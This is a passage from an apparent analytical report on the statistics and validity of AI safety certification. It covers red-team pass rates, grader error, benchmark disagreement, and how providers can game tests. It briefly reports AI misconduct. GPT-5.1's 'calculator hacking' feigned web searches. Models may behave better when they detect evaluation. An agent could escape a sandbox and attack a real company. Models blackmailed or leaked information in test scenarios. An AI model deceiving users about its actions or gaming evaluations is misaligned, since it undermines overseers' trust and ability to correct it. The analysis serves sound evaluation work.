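Kaur assumes a budget of 100,000 independent tests. If the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even passing every test cannot shift the odds by a factor of two. At that rate, the example provider could have nearly 140 failures a day. Kaur argues that for harms this rare, evaluators should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. Help with building chemical, biological or nuclear weapons might be this rare, but Kaur does not claim that it is, because nobody has good estimates of the rates.

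The boundary depends on the number of tests and the rate used for comparison. OpenAI's researchers automatically graded about 700,000 replies from GPT-5.4, seven times Kaur's test budget. With 700,000 independent tests, the same calculation puts the boundary at about 2 in a million. But these were replies to ordinary users, and a test that needs an expert attacker or a specialist grader costs far more. Kaur also uses an acceptable rate half as high for comparison, which makes the two rates harder to tell apart. Comparing with a model that almost never fails would take about half as many tests for the same shift in the odds.

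Large samples have limits too. Williams and colleagues, searching for new kinds of misbehaviour, assumed that their audit would catch any type that appeared at least ten times among the 700,000 replies. Allowing for up to ten new types, they could rule out only those with a rate of 0.00286 percent or more. The rule of three would give a bound nearly seven times lower, but it applies only if the auditors would notice a single case. If a catastrophic failure occurred once in 10 million conversations, the example provider could expect one every day, yet the researchers point out that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss it.

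### When 3,000 tests count as fewer

The calculations so far treat all 3,000 tests as independent, but testers often write a smaller set of templates and produce variants of each. Suppose they wrote 120 templates with 25 variants each. If the model refuses one variant of a request for help with a forged invoice, it will probably refuse most of the other 24, so the later variants add less information than the first.

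Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, which goes back to Kish's work on surveys in 1965. As *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains, it is the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have if every observation were independent. For groups of equal size the formula is:

design effect = 1 + (group size − 1) × correlation within a group

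With 25 variants per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. The 3,000 tests then carry about as much information as 882 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.1 percent to about 0.34 percent, or 34,000 failures a day at the example provider's volume. If the variants of each template always produced the same outcome, the tests would carry only as much information as 120 independent ones, and the bound would be 2.5 percent. Kaur cautions that using the reduced number in the formula for the bound gives only an approximation, and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation.

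A correlation of 0.1 may be too low. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, found a correlation of 0.258 among responses to the same prompt. With 20 responses per prompt, its 2,400 responses gave as much information as 407 independent ones. The study did not measure safety failures, and the correlation may differ in other tests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured the effect of grouped questions on the margin of error for Anthropic models on three question sets. On DROP, which has several questions about each passage of text, the correct margin of error was 3.05 times the one that ignored the grouping, a design effect of about nine. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was 1.10.

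Testers therefore have to measure the correlation, but they can't do that from the pass/fail results of a clean run, because every result is the same. They could estimate it from less serious failures in the same run, or from another model that fails some of the tests. Readers can't work out the correlation from a certificate that reports only the total.

Repeated answers to one prompt raise the same problem, and Miller warns against counting them as independent. Anthropic tested Claude 2, an earlier model, by sampling five answers to each of 328 prompts, and its model card reported four cases in which the model did worse than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates a 95 percent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent for the rate per prompt. The rate per answer would be more relevant to users, but nobody can calculate it from the card because Anthropic did not report how many individual answers were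 harmful.

The problem is greatest when the attackers adapt. An expert may send a model a hundred messages, adjusting each one to the last reply, until the model complies or the expert stops. These messages are one trial because each depends on the earlier ones and all are part of a single attempt. A second trial would have to start from the beginning, with a different tester or random seed, and use nothing from the first. Kaur considers counting each message as a trial the most likely way to misuse the framework in an evaluator's favour.

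If the 3,000 tests in the example certificate were really 30 campaigns of 100 messages each, the upper bound would be 9.5 percent per campaign. A buyer would then need an estimate of how many determined attackers the service faces. Multiplying the bound by 10 million requests a day would make no sense, because most requests are not part of an attack.

### Whether the test can find failures

A clean red-team result is reassuring only if the tests would have caught an unsafe model. Testers can check this by running the suite on a positive control, a system they already know to be unsafe. If that system fails many of the tests, a clean result on another model is informative. If it passes them all, the prompts may be too weak or the grader may be missing harmful answers.

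A control can also measure how often the grader errs. If the testers find that the grader recognises only half of the critical failures, the 0.1 percent bound in the example certificate applies only to the failures the grader would catch. The bound on all critical failures is then about 0.2 percent, or 20,000 a day.

Kaur shows that testers also need to know how the procedure performs on acceptable systems. If an attack campaign succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones, acceptable models withstand it nine times as often, so one failed campaign shifts the odds toward safety by a factor of nine. With a fixed set of prompts, it would take about 4,400 clean tests to shift the odds as much when the elevated rate is 1 in 1,000.

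Another campaign might also succeed against 90 percent of unsafe models, but against 85 percent of acceptable ones. An acceptable model is then only 1.5 times as likely as an unsafe one to withstand it (15 percent against 10 percent). Five failed campaigns of this kind in a row raise the odds that a model is acceptable by a factor of 7.6, less than a single failed campaign of the other kind does. A tester who advertises a 90 percent success rate against unsafe models could be running either kind.

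These rates are illustrations, and Kaur did not measure them on real procedures. The caption to Kaur's table also wrongly describes one run of the better campaign and five runs of the worse one as providing amounts of evidence that differ by a factor of about 100. By the paper's own figures, the amounts are nearly equal. The argument still holds because the difference for each campaign is large.

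According to Kaur, laboratories often build suitable unsafe models for their own research but almost never report how their tests perform on those models. The acceptable rate is harder to measure because it requires a model that everyone agrees is safe enough. A control can also mislead if the model under test detects that it is being evaluated and behaves better than usual, while the control does not.

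OpenAI's study includes a partial check of this kind. GPT-5.1 had developed a habit, which the company calls "calculator hacking", of using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues later applied their automated audit to simulated conversations with the model and found that the audit would have exposed the habit before release. They describe this as limited evidence because it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour. The audit might not detect a rarer or better hidden behaviour.

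### Pass marks and severity grades

Some schemes might set a pass mark, such as 99 percent, instead of requiring zero failures. A model could fail 30 of 3,000 tests and still pass. The 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate would be about 1.35 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for a model with no failures. At the example provider's volume, those bounds correspond to 135,000 and 10,000 possible failures a day.

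A pass rate of 99 percent in the test also does not establish a harm rate below 1 percent, because the model may by chance have failed less often than it usually would. To show a harm rate below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, the testers could accept at most 20 failures in 3,000 tests. The required number of tests grows quickly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit, and *CORE-RL* suggests that testers start small and add more tests only while a pass still looks possible. Testers who do this should set the stopping rule in advance, since each extra look at the results gives an unsafe system another chance to pass.

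*AILuminate* sets a much stricter published threshold for its top grade, "Excellent". A system earns it if no more than 0.1 percent of its responses violate the benchmark's rules. The lower grades depend on how the system compares with a reference. In a suite of 3,000 prompts, 0.1 percent would allow three failures, but the upper bound on the true failure rate would then be 0.26 percent. Even a run with no failures would only just support the claim that the true rate is below 0.1 percent.

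The strictness of a zero-failure requirement depends on the number of tests. A model that fails on average once in 10,000 requests would pass all of 520 tests 95 percent of the time, but all of 10,000 tests only 37 percent of the time. The requirement therefore gives providers a reason to prefer a short test. A scheme could avoid this by setting the highest acceptable upper bound on the failure rate and letting the testers work out how many tests they need.

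The example certificate reports no *critical* failures, so the result also depends on the severity scale. Suppose the testers recorded 60 failures one grade below critical. The upper bound on the rate of critical failures would still be 0.1 percent, but the bound for both grades combined would be about 2.5 percent. If the scheme's owner lowered the threshold for critical failures and half of the 60 met it, the provider would no longer have a result of zero critical failures, even though the model had not changed.

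Automated grading also requires choosing a cut-off. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a grader that scores answers at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and counted answers scoring 0.75 or higher as harmful. A buyer would learn more from the number of answers at each score than from a single count above a cut-off, and testers who use such a scale must already have recorded those numbers.

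### Forecasting failures that the tests did not find

A test that records only pass or fail discards information about how likely a model is to comply with a dangerous request. A model that refuses once may comply one time in 50, or one time in a billion, if asked repeatedly. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these differences in probability to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test.

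For each prompt, the researchers estimate the probability that the model produces the harmful output. They can do this by sampling many answers or, with less computation, by calculating the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful text. They then convert the probabilities to a logarithmic scale and take the ten riskiest prompts. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes such as record floods, the highest scores often lie close to a straight line when plotted on the right scale against how rare such prompts are. The researchers fit a line to these ten scores and extend it to estimate how risky the worst of, say, 90,000 prompts would be.

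Tests of the method used requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts based on 100 to 1,000 prompts, for deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, were within a factor of ten of the true worst-case probability 72 percent of the time. This rose to 86 percent when 900 prompts were used to forecast for 90,000. The method underestimated the risk about a third of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical model. An error of up to a factor of ten is large, but a forecast could still warn a developer about a danger that caused no failures in testing.

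The forecasts depend on the test prompts coming from the same distribution as the real requests, and on the straight line continuing beyond the data. Only ten prompts determine the line, so an unusual selection can skew it. Jones and colleagues also assume that users do not adapt their requests to the model's replies, which a determined attacker would do. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful text, although a smaller experiment with sampled answers also gave fairly accurate forecasts.

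The example provider would have to extrapolate further than the method's developers did. They tested it on deployments up to about 1,000 times as large as the test set, but one day of the provider's traffic is more than 3,000 times as large as its set of 3,000 tests. The provider would also need a probability of failure for each prompt, which a count of critical failures does not provide. Testers could estimate these probabilities by sampling each prompt a hundred times or more, but if the model never failed, they could not fit a line to the results.

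Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probabilities. They alter the internal activity of a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the copy, and weight each answer by how likely the original model would be to produce it. This let them estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The altered copies might also make good positive controls. But the method requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the researchers tested it only on five fairly small open models.

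They also found that rewording a request can greatly change how often a model gives a harmful answer. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 model would give a harmful answer about once in a million attempts. For the riskiest of 25 rewordings, the estimate was 19 percent. A test suite with only the original question would almost certainly record a pass, even if the testers asked it a thousand times.

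*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that an outside tester could use without the model's weights. The tester starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the worst responses, and searches for similar prompts that do worse still. Multiplying the proportions of prompts kept at each step can give an estimate of a very small probability from as few as 200 evaluations. So far Eshra and colleagues have used the method to find extremely long or repetitive answers, which waste computing power but are not dangerous in the way a certificate's critical failures would be. The prompts come from an artificial distribution, and the researchers warn against reading the results as estimates of how often a failure happens in real use.

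## Whether the tests measure the harms that matter

More tests would give the example provider a tighter bound on its failure rate, but only for the kinds of input the testers used and the failures their grader could recognise. A buyer who goes from "the model passed these tests" to "the model is safe in use" relies on four further premises:

- The test inputs resemble what the system will meet in use.
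- The scoring rule catches the harm.
- Customers use the configuration that the testers examined.
- A model that resists the inputs in the suite also resists harmful inputs outside it.

If any of these is false, a model can pass every test and still be unsafe. Researchers have found problems with all four.

### Test prompts and real requests

Kaur compared two public suites, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries that real users had sent to chatbots, measuring similarity once by shared words and once by meaning. On both measures, the suites' prompts were more than three times as similar to each other (0.18 and 0.19) as to the real queries (about 0.06). Part of this gap is unsurprising, because ordinary queries range from recipes to spreadsheets and probably don't resemble each other much either.

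The two suites were also about as far from each other as from the real queries, so running both does not bring a provider's testing any closer to ordinary use. Kaur also calls the suites partly redundant, which is hard to reconcile with the distance between them.

The comparison covers only ordinary traffic. AdvBench's prompts are hostile by design, and a suite can differ greatly from everyday use while closely matching what attackers send. Nobody outside the AI companies can easily check how closely a suite matches real attacks, because Kaur knows of no large public collection of them. Kaur would rather see researchers build one than enlarge the existing suites.

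A mismatch between the suite and real traffic matters most when failures are concentrated in a type of request the suite barely covers. Suppose the example provider's model gives dangerous advice in half of its answers to health questions in Portuguese. If the suite contains one such question, the model has an even chance of passing it. If such questions make up 1 percent of real traffic, the service gives 50,000 dangerous answers a day. The bound from the previous section would not reveal this problem, because it applies to the mix of prompts in the suite.

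### Sampling from a defined use

The Austrian certification company TÜV Austria and its academic partners want developers to define the use first and then draw the tests from it. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, set out the principle, and Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, describe the audit catalogue that TÜV Austria built on it. A developer must do three things:

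- describe the application domain precisely enough for an outsider to draw random samples from it
- set minimum performance requirements based on the risks
- test the finished model against those requirements on fresh, independent samples that neither the model nor its developers have seen

Schweighofer and colleagues use an example to explain why audits need a sampling plan. A system looks for scratches on painted metal parts, 80 percent of them blue and 20 percent red. If auditors pick parts at random from production and the system is right 80 percent of the time, it could be judging every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. If they pick equal numbers of each colour, a system that is right 80 percent of the time must judge at least 60 percent of the red parts correctly. Pass rates are ambiguous in the same way. A model could score 99 percent on a suite that is mostly about fraud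 while failing all of the few prompts on self-harm.

The auditors have found such mistakes. In one typical case, the developer trained and tested a system only on data from German-speaking countries but meant to sell it across Europe. In another, the test set included images from the same video as the training data, which made the system look better at handling new images than it was.

Nessler and colleagues also reject fixed test sets for certification, because knowledge of the questions would sooner or later influence training. This objection would rule out most public test suites. TÜV Austria sells audits based on these ideas, so it has a commercial interest in them. Schweighofer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is not part of an accredited scheme or of the official assessment that the EU's AI Act requires for some systems.

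The approach would suit the bank's assistant fairly well. The bank could define the domain as the first messages that retail customers send about accounts, cards and loans, in the languages it supports. It could then draw a random sample from recent conversations, with the customers' permission, and set a maximum rate for wrong balances or unauthorised refunds.

It fits the example provider's model poorly. Other companies build products on the model, and the mix of requests changes whenever one of them launches something new. The provider could sample last month's traffic, but next month's might be quite different.

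Nessler and colleagues discuss a deeper problem with general-purpose assistants. A scratch detector gets its input from a camera, but an assistant's users write their own input and can rephrase it until they get what they want. Testers can measure how an assistant responds to a random sample of typical first prompts, but the results do not predict how it will respond to someone deliberately seeking a harmful answer. Nessler and colleagues argue that it is easier to certify the narrower requirement that a system should not produce unethical content nobody asked for, because this leaves out users with hostile aims.

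### What the scoring rule counts

A scoring rule can be clear and still measure the wrong thing. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) imagine a rule that treats a response as harmful if it contains the word "hibiscus".

They also found a less obvious problem in a set of 160 prompts that another research team had written to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. Several asked for help that any reasonable reading of those policies allows, such as tips on adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts on political activities, only one would clearly have led to a violation of OpenAI's policy if the model had complied. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. The other team had reported that attacks in this category succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on two OpenAI models, but in many of those cases the models may have been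 giving ordinary help.

Such prompts can make a safe model look dangerous. If the grader is accurate, however, they make the model look safer than the evidence supports, because the model cannot fail them. If 1,000 of the example certificate's 3,000 prompts were harmless, only 2,000 real tests would remain, and the upper bound would rise from 0.1 to 0.15 percent.

Graders make mistakes too, whether they are people, simple word-matching programs or other language models. They miss some harmful answers and wrongly flag some harmless ones. Chouldechova and colleagues show how both errors affect the failure rate that testers can expect to report:

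reported rate = (share of harmful answers caught × true rate) + (share of harmless answers wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

In their example, attacks succeed half the time on each of two models, and the grader grades 80 percent of each model's answers correctly. Yet the average reported success rates are 46 percent for the first model and 60 percent for the second. This happens if the grader catches 76 percent of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16 percent of its harmless ones, compared with 90 and 30 percent for the second. A buyer would think the first model safer, although the only difference is in the grader's error rates on the two models' answers.

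The example is invented, but graders do treat models differently. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two graders often marked Claude 2.1's unusual way of responding safely as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

The example certificate reports zero critical failures in 3,000 tests, but a grader that wrongly flagged just one harmless answer in 1,000 would have a 95 percent chance of raising at least one false alarm in that many tests. The result therefore suggests that the grader almost never raises a false alarm, or that somebody reviewed the flagged answers and dismissed them. A grader set to avoid false alarms may miss more real failures, and a reviewer who works for the provider may be too lenient. Buyers should ask how many answers the grader flagged before anyone reviewed them.

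### Comparing attack success rates

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates often cannot be validly compared, which matters to a buyer comparing two certificates. A comparison is valid only if both rates estimate the same quantity and each measures it accurately. Medical researchers would not compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, but AI researchers often make similar comparisons without noticing.

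In one published study, one attack method succeeded on 89 percent of prompts and another on 31 percent against the same model. But the researchers collected 392 answers per prompt for the first method and scored the most promising one, while they scored a single answer for the second. An attack with a 1 percent chance of working on each attempt will work at least once in 392 attempts about 98 percent of the time, so the gap in success rates does not show which method is better.

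One model can have very different attack success rates depending on how the test is run. Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model, had a rate of 31 percent when it answered each of the 160 policy prompts once. When Chouldechova and colleagues collected 50 answers to each prompt and counted a success if any was harmful, the rate was 83 percent. They used a different grader and different settings, so the way of counting may not explain the whole difference. Either figure could be reported as the model's "attack success rate".

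The example certificate does not give the number of answers per test. If its 3,000 tests allowed one answer each, a competitor that passed 2,000 tests with ten answers each may well have faced a harder evaluation. Readers can correct for this only if the testers kept detailed records.

Chouldechova and colleagues do not claim that every rate is meaningless. A provider can compare the rates of two versions of its own model if it uses the same prompts, number of attempts and scoring rule for both, and has checked that the grader is equally accurate on each. Comparing certificates from two schemes is much harder.

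### Wrongful refusals

A model that refused every request would pass all 3,000 tests on the example certificate, but it would be useless, and refusals can themselves do harm. For example, a customer whose account has just been emptied might ask her bank's assistant how card thieves work. If the assistant mistook this for a request for help with fraud and refused to answer, she would go without information she urgently needed.

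Testers can check for this with prompts that a model should answer. XSTest, one of the eight suites in Kaur's study, has 250 of them. A certificate that counted both harmful answers and wrongful refusals would be much harder to earn with a model that refuses too much. If the example provider's model wrongly refused 1 percent of requests, customers would get 100,000 unnecessary refusals a day, and the provider's certificate would not show them.

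*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) classified 24 of 40 safety benchmarks for AI agents as measuring safety only.

A badly chosen score can even reward a system that makes no judgements at all. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, a benchmark that shows a model 571 records of what an agent did and asks whether each was unsafe. Its main score, called F1, combines the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct (precision) with the share of unsafe records that the model finds (recall):

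F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In R-Judge, 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.690. That score is higher than those of five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The program's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on safe records and its accuracy on unsafe ones, is only 0.5.

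AgentHarm, another benchmark in the study, has a similar weakness. It gives agents harmful tasks and scores them by how much of each task they complete, so an agent that agrees to help but does the task badly can look safe. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm safety score of the 18 models in the main comparison, and incompetence may be part of the reason. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because Mistral Nemo did slightly worse on a test of difficult science questions and still had a much lower safety score (0.35 against 0.89).

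### The tested system and the deployed one

The bank's own configuration can make its assistant unsafe even if the model passes every test, as the missing refund limit showed. Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, measured how much a single instruction can matter. Three AI agents played a game in which each held some resources and decided how much to contribute to a shared target. If they fell short, a rule determined which agent would drop out. Chen kept the agents, task and prompt the same and changed only this rule, over 33,924 games with seven models.

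Changing the rule moved the average share of agents who dropped out by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. No rule was safest for every model. Removing the richest agent worked best with Gemini 3 Pro but worst with four other models. With GPT-5.1, the wording alone had a large effect, even though the payoffs were identical. When the instructions named the agent who would bear the loss, the others let that agent drop out in 81 percent of games, compared with 22 percent when the instructions did not name it.

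This was a simple game, and the percentages would not apply to a bank. But the result shows that one sentence in the instructions can change how safely the same model behaves. Every customer of the example provider writes its own instructions, and the red-team tests may not have covered any of them.

Test environments also differ from real ones. Of the 40 agent benchmarks in the taxonomy, 34 run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent's actions should not affect anything outside, and 26 give the agent only a restricted set of tools. These limits are meant to keep tests from sending real emails or moving real money. But an agent that behaves well with three simulated tools may not do so with 30 live ones.

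A sandbox can also fail. Suppose testers ask an agent to break into an imaginary company's server, but somebody has left the test machine connected to the internet, and the agent breaks into a real company instead. The scoring rule might record only whether the agent found the password it was looking for, in which case the score would not show that a real company had been attacked.

If an agent broke into another system during a test, part of the fault would lie with the testing organisation, which should have isolated the machine, monitored the agent and stopped it. A pass rate measures what a model does in the tests, so a buyer cannot learn from it whether the testers set up the network properly or how long they took to notice a break-in. Finding this out takes an audit of the organisation. If the provider runs its own tests, these facts also show how safely it handles its models.

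### Inputs outside the suite

No suite can contain every harmful request, so a buyer has to hope that a model that resists the ones in it will also resist others. Kaur distinguishes a model that has learned to refuse particular wordings from one that avoids the harm however someone asks for it. Both could get the same pass rate. One question described in the previous section almost never produced a harmful answer in one wording but did so 19 percent of the time in another.

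Wang and colleagues looked at whether a good score on one agent-safety benchmark predicts a good score on another. Besides AgentHarm and R-Judge, they used InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent resists prompt injections. The last column below gives the share of R-Judge's safe records that the model labels as safe. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Model | AgentHarm | InjecAgent | R-Judge, safe records recognised |
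|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| o3-mini | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Mistral Large | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

A buyer who chose by AgentHarm would pick Llama 3.1 8B, which did badly on InjecAgent and labelled nearly every safe record unsafe. A buyer who chose by InjecAgent would prefer GPT-4.1 nano, which completed much more of the harmful tasks. As Wang and colleagues point out, the three benchmarks measure different behaviours, so their disagreement does not make any of them invalid. It does mean that none of them can be used alone as a measure of safety in general.

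Resistance did seem to carry over between similar tests. Models with good AgentHarm scores also tended to resist a separate set of harmful requests that used jailbreaks, even after an adjustment for general knowledge. The correlation across 19 models was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both tests ranked the models identically, but the uncertainty interval was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. Wang and colleagues also ran each model only once per benchmark. Small comparisons like this can easily mislead, and an apparent trade-off they saw among seven models disappeared when they tested 18.

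*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those claiming to measure the same capability usually ranked models in a similar order. Benchmarks for refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content often agreed little or not at all, even when they had the same label. The paper does not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made, since a concept like bias may have several parts that vary independently. For a buyer, though, two certificates that both mention "refusal testing" may have little in common.

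Attackers who adapt to a model's responses do better than the results of a fixed suite suggest. Kaur recommends that testers also report how a model performs on reworded prompts and on types of attack that the suite leaves out. A much worse result on either would show that the main result depends on the particular prompts. A scheme could require both figures without publishing the prompts.

### Safetywashing and security theatre

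*Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmark scores with general ability across dozens of models. Many safety scores rose with general ability and with the computing power used in training. A company could therefore present a more capable model as a safer one without having done any safety work, which is the practice the title refers to.

Later evidence suggests that whether safety scores rise with general ability depends on the measure. In Wang and colleagues' study, scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had a correlation of 0.71 with balanced accuracy on R-Judge, but only 0.16 with the share of safe records that a model recognised. In fictional scenarios that gave a model the chance to blackmail someone or leak information, models with higher MMLU scores tended to behave worse. A rising safety score may therefore reflect better general ability on one test but not on another,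 and a scheme's owner would have to check this for each test it uses.

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, borrowed the term "security theater", which describes measures that reassure people without protecting them. At the time, an American executive order mentioned red teaming eight times but did not specify what testers should look for, who should take part or what should happen to the findings. Feffer and colleagues studied six exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two early Claude models, and found little agreement on these questions. Some testers with limited time kept returning to the same risk because harmful answers were easy to get there, so harder areas may have gone untested. Examples of the harmful behaviour were public for only half of the exercises.

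Feffer and colleagues called it theatre to use red teaming as a catch-all answer to regulators' concerns about safety, but they did not call red teaming itself theatre. They had to rely on what companies disclosed, and the companies may have done better work in private.

The executive order is no longer in force, and some of the vagueness has gone. AIUC-1 specifies which kinds of behaviour outsiders must test and how often. Feffer and colleagues proposed a list of questions for every red-team exercise, including which version the testers used, what level of risk was acceptable and whether others could repeat the work. But Harvey's announcement of its 3,000 tests, as described earlier, covers none of these three points.

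Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, argue that testing a sample of a language model's responses can support a prediction about the rest but cannot guarantee that the prediction is right. Even a simple computer program has too many possible paths to test them all, and the problem is far worse for a language model. In their view, companies' safety claims have become acceptable more because of the practices and announcements surrounding the tests than because of what the tests can show.

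Critics are right that testing cannot guarantee safety, but that is a very high standard. Drug trials don't guarantee that a medicine is safe for the next patient either, and regulators still learn a great deal from them. The criticism applies most to providers that present a test result as proof of safety, and much less to those that state what they tested and how uncertain the result is.

Testing can also uncover unknown faults, a use that the debate about pass rates tends to obscure. A single harmful answer that testers can reproduce proves that the model can give it, however many other tests the model passes. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this use of red teaming from their criticism, because testers looking for unknown faults need examples that engineers can work on rather than a comparable rate.

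When testers find a fault, developers can retrain the model on the prompts that exposed it and test again. Some of the organisations in Feffer and colleagues' study used the first round of results to decide which risks to examine next. Anthropic published 38,961 attacks from one of its exercises, which others could use to test their own models. A certificate that lists the faults found, the repairs and the retest results may therefore be more reassuring than one that reports only that testers found no faults.

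A clean run can still support a narrow claim. The example provider could state that, in June, testers made 3,000 single attempts in English to get help with fraud from a named version of its model with default settings, and the grader marked none of the answers as critical. It could add how often the grader missed harmful answers in a trial on known examples, and how many harmless requests the model refused. A bank could compare each part of that claim with its own plans and see, for instance, that nobody had tested the model in Spanish or with access to customers' accounts.

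## How a provider can pass without being safer

Even a test suite that covers the right harms can mislead a buyer if the provider has gamed it, improving the certified measure without improving the safety it stands for. A company can do this deliberately by submitting a cautious version of its model and selling a less cautious one. But a result can also stop reflecting safety when engineers try in good faith to raise a score, or when a software update changes the system after the test and nobody notices.

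Customers run the same risk whether a provider cheated or released a faulty update, but the certifier should respond differently. A provider that cheated should lose its certificate, while one with a faulty update should fix it and retake the test. The two can look identical from outside, so an auditor who finds a discrepancy should be slow to call it fraud.

| Route | Deliberate gaming | How it happens without bad intent |
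|---|---|---|
| Tuning to known test items | The provider trains its model to refuse the suite's exact prompts | The prompts are on the public internet and end up in the training data |
| Choosing what to submit | The provider submits a version it does not plan to sell | The provider compares several candidates and releases the best one |
| Retesting until a pass | The provider repeats the test without changing anything and reports only the last result | The provider repairs a fault and asks for a new test |
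| Narrowing the scope | The provider leaves out a product it knows to be weak | The provider starts with one product to save money |
| Serving something else | The provider sends some customers' requests to a cheaper model | An update introduces a formatting error |

The best-documented cases come from tests of model capabilities, such as writing software, rather than from safety certification. They are evidence that these routes work, but not that any certified provider has used them.

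### Tuning to known test items

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. A model reads a description of a bug and writes a fix, which hidden tests then check. OpenAI released the set in 2024 and reported its own models' scores on it. It has since stopped doing so, and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026).

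OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original programmer's repair, or exact details of the problem description, for some problems. Gemini could reproduce the task and the repair from a problem's identification number alone. GPT-5 had access to the answers and might have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks.

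The problems come from public code that many developers train on, and the models learned them along with the rest of their training data. OpenAI does not accuse anyone of training on the answers deliberately.

The audit also found flawed tests or descriptions in at least 59.4 percent of 138 problems, although three experts had reviewed every problem before the set's release. An earlier model had often failed these 138 problems, so the share for all 500 is probably lower. Some tests required details that the description never mentioned, which gave an advantage to models that had already seen the answer.

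Switching to a new test helps only for a while. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and the best scores on its public part rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then audited that part too. Some of the rise may be real progress, but the scores alone don't show how much.

A provider can also tune its model to a test without seeing any of the test items. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They found that raising the site's share of a model's training data from zero to 70 percent increased its win rate on a separate test with similar questions from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit on other tasks. Such training may still improve safety, since a model trained on many fraud requests may become better at refusing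 fraud. A certifier still has to check whether the improvement extends to other kinds of request.

A model tuned to familiar prompts fails more often on new ones. Suppose the example provider's model passes all 3,000 known tests but fails six of 300 new ones of the same kind. If its true failure rate were at or below the certificate's upper bound of 0.1 percent, the chance of six or more failures in 300 tests would be less than one in a million.

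Certifiers can counter tuning by writing prompts privately and replacing them often. OpenAI also recommends password-protecting published test sets and adding "canary strings", marker texts that let developers filter the sets out of training data. However, a provider that runs its own servers receives every prompt the testers send. A private test set therefore stays private after its first use only if the provider agrees not to keep the prompts and somebody can check that it doesn't.

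### Choosing what to submit

Chatbot Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to the Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports a test of how much luck affects rankings on Chatbot Arena, in which two identical copies of one model were submitted under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Both scores had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap is unsurprising. Still, a company that published only the higher score would have gained four places without improving its model. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

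The general size of the advantage is less certain. In the paper's simulations, testing ten versions adds about 100 points in one passage, while testing 20 adds about 50 in another. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on the simulations, and anyone with access could repeat it.

Choosing among candidate versions is normal engineering, and customers benefit if a developer releases the safest of five. But the chosen version's score will still tend to overstate its safety, because the top score is usually due partly to luck. A certifier can remove this effect by asking the provider to name its chosen version and then testing that version on new prompts.

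Singh and colleagues propose publishing every submitted score, with no option to withdraw one, and limiting each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. A buyer can ask how many versions the testers saw and whether the provider sells the certified one.

### Retesting until a pass

As calculated earlier, a model with a true failure rate of 0.1 percent has about a 5 percent chance of passing all 3,000 tests. If the provider may try again with new prompts, the chance of at least one clean run in k attempts is:

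1 − (1 − 0.0497)^k

| Independent attempts | Chance of at least one clean run |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 5% |
| 5 | about 23% |
| 10 | about 40% |
| 20 | about 64% |
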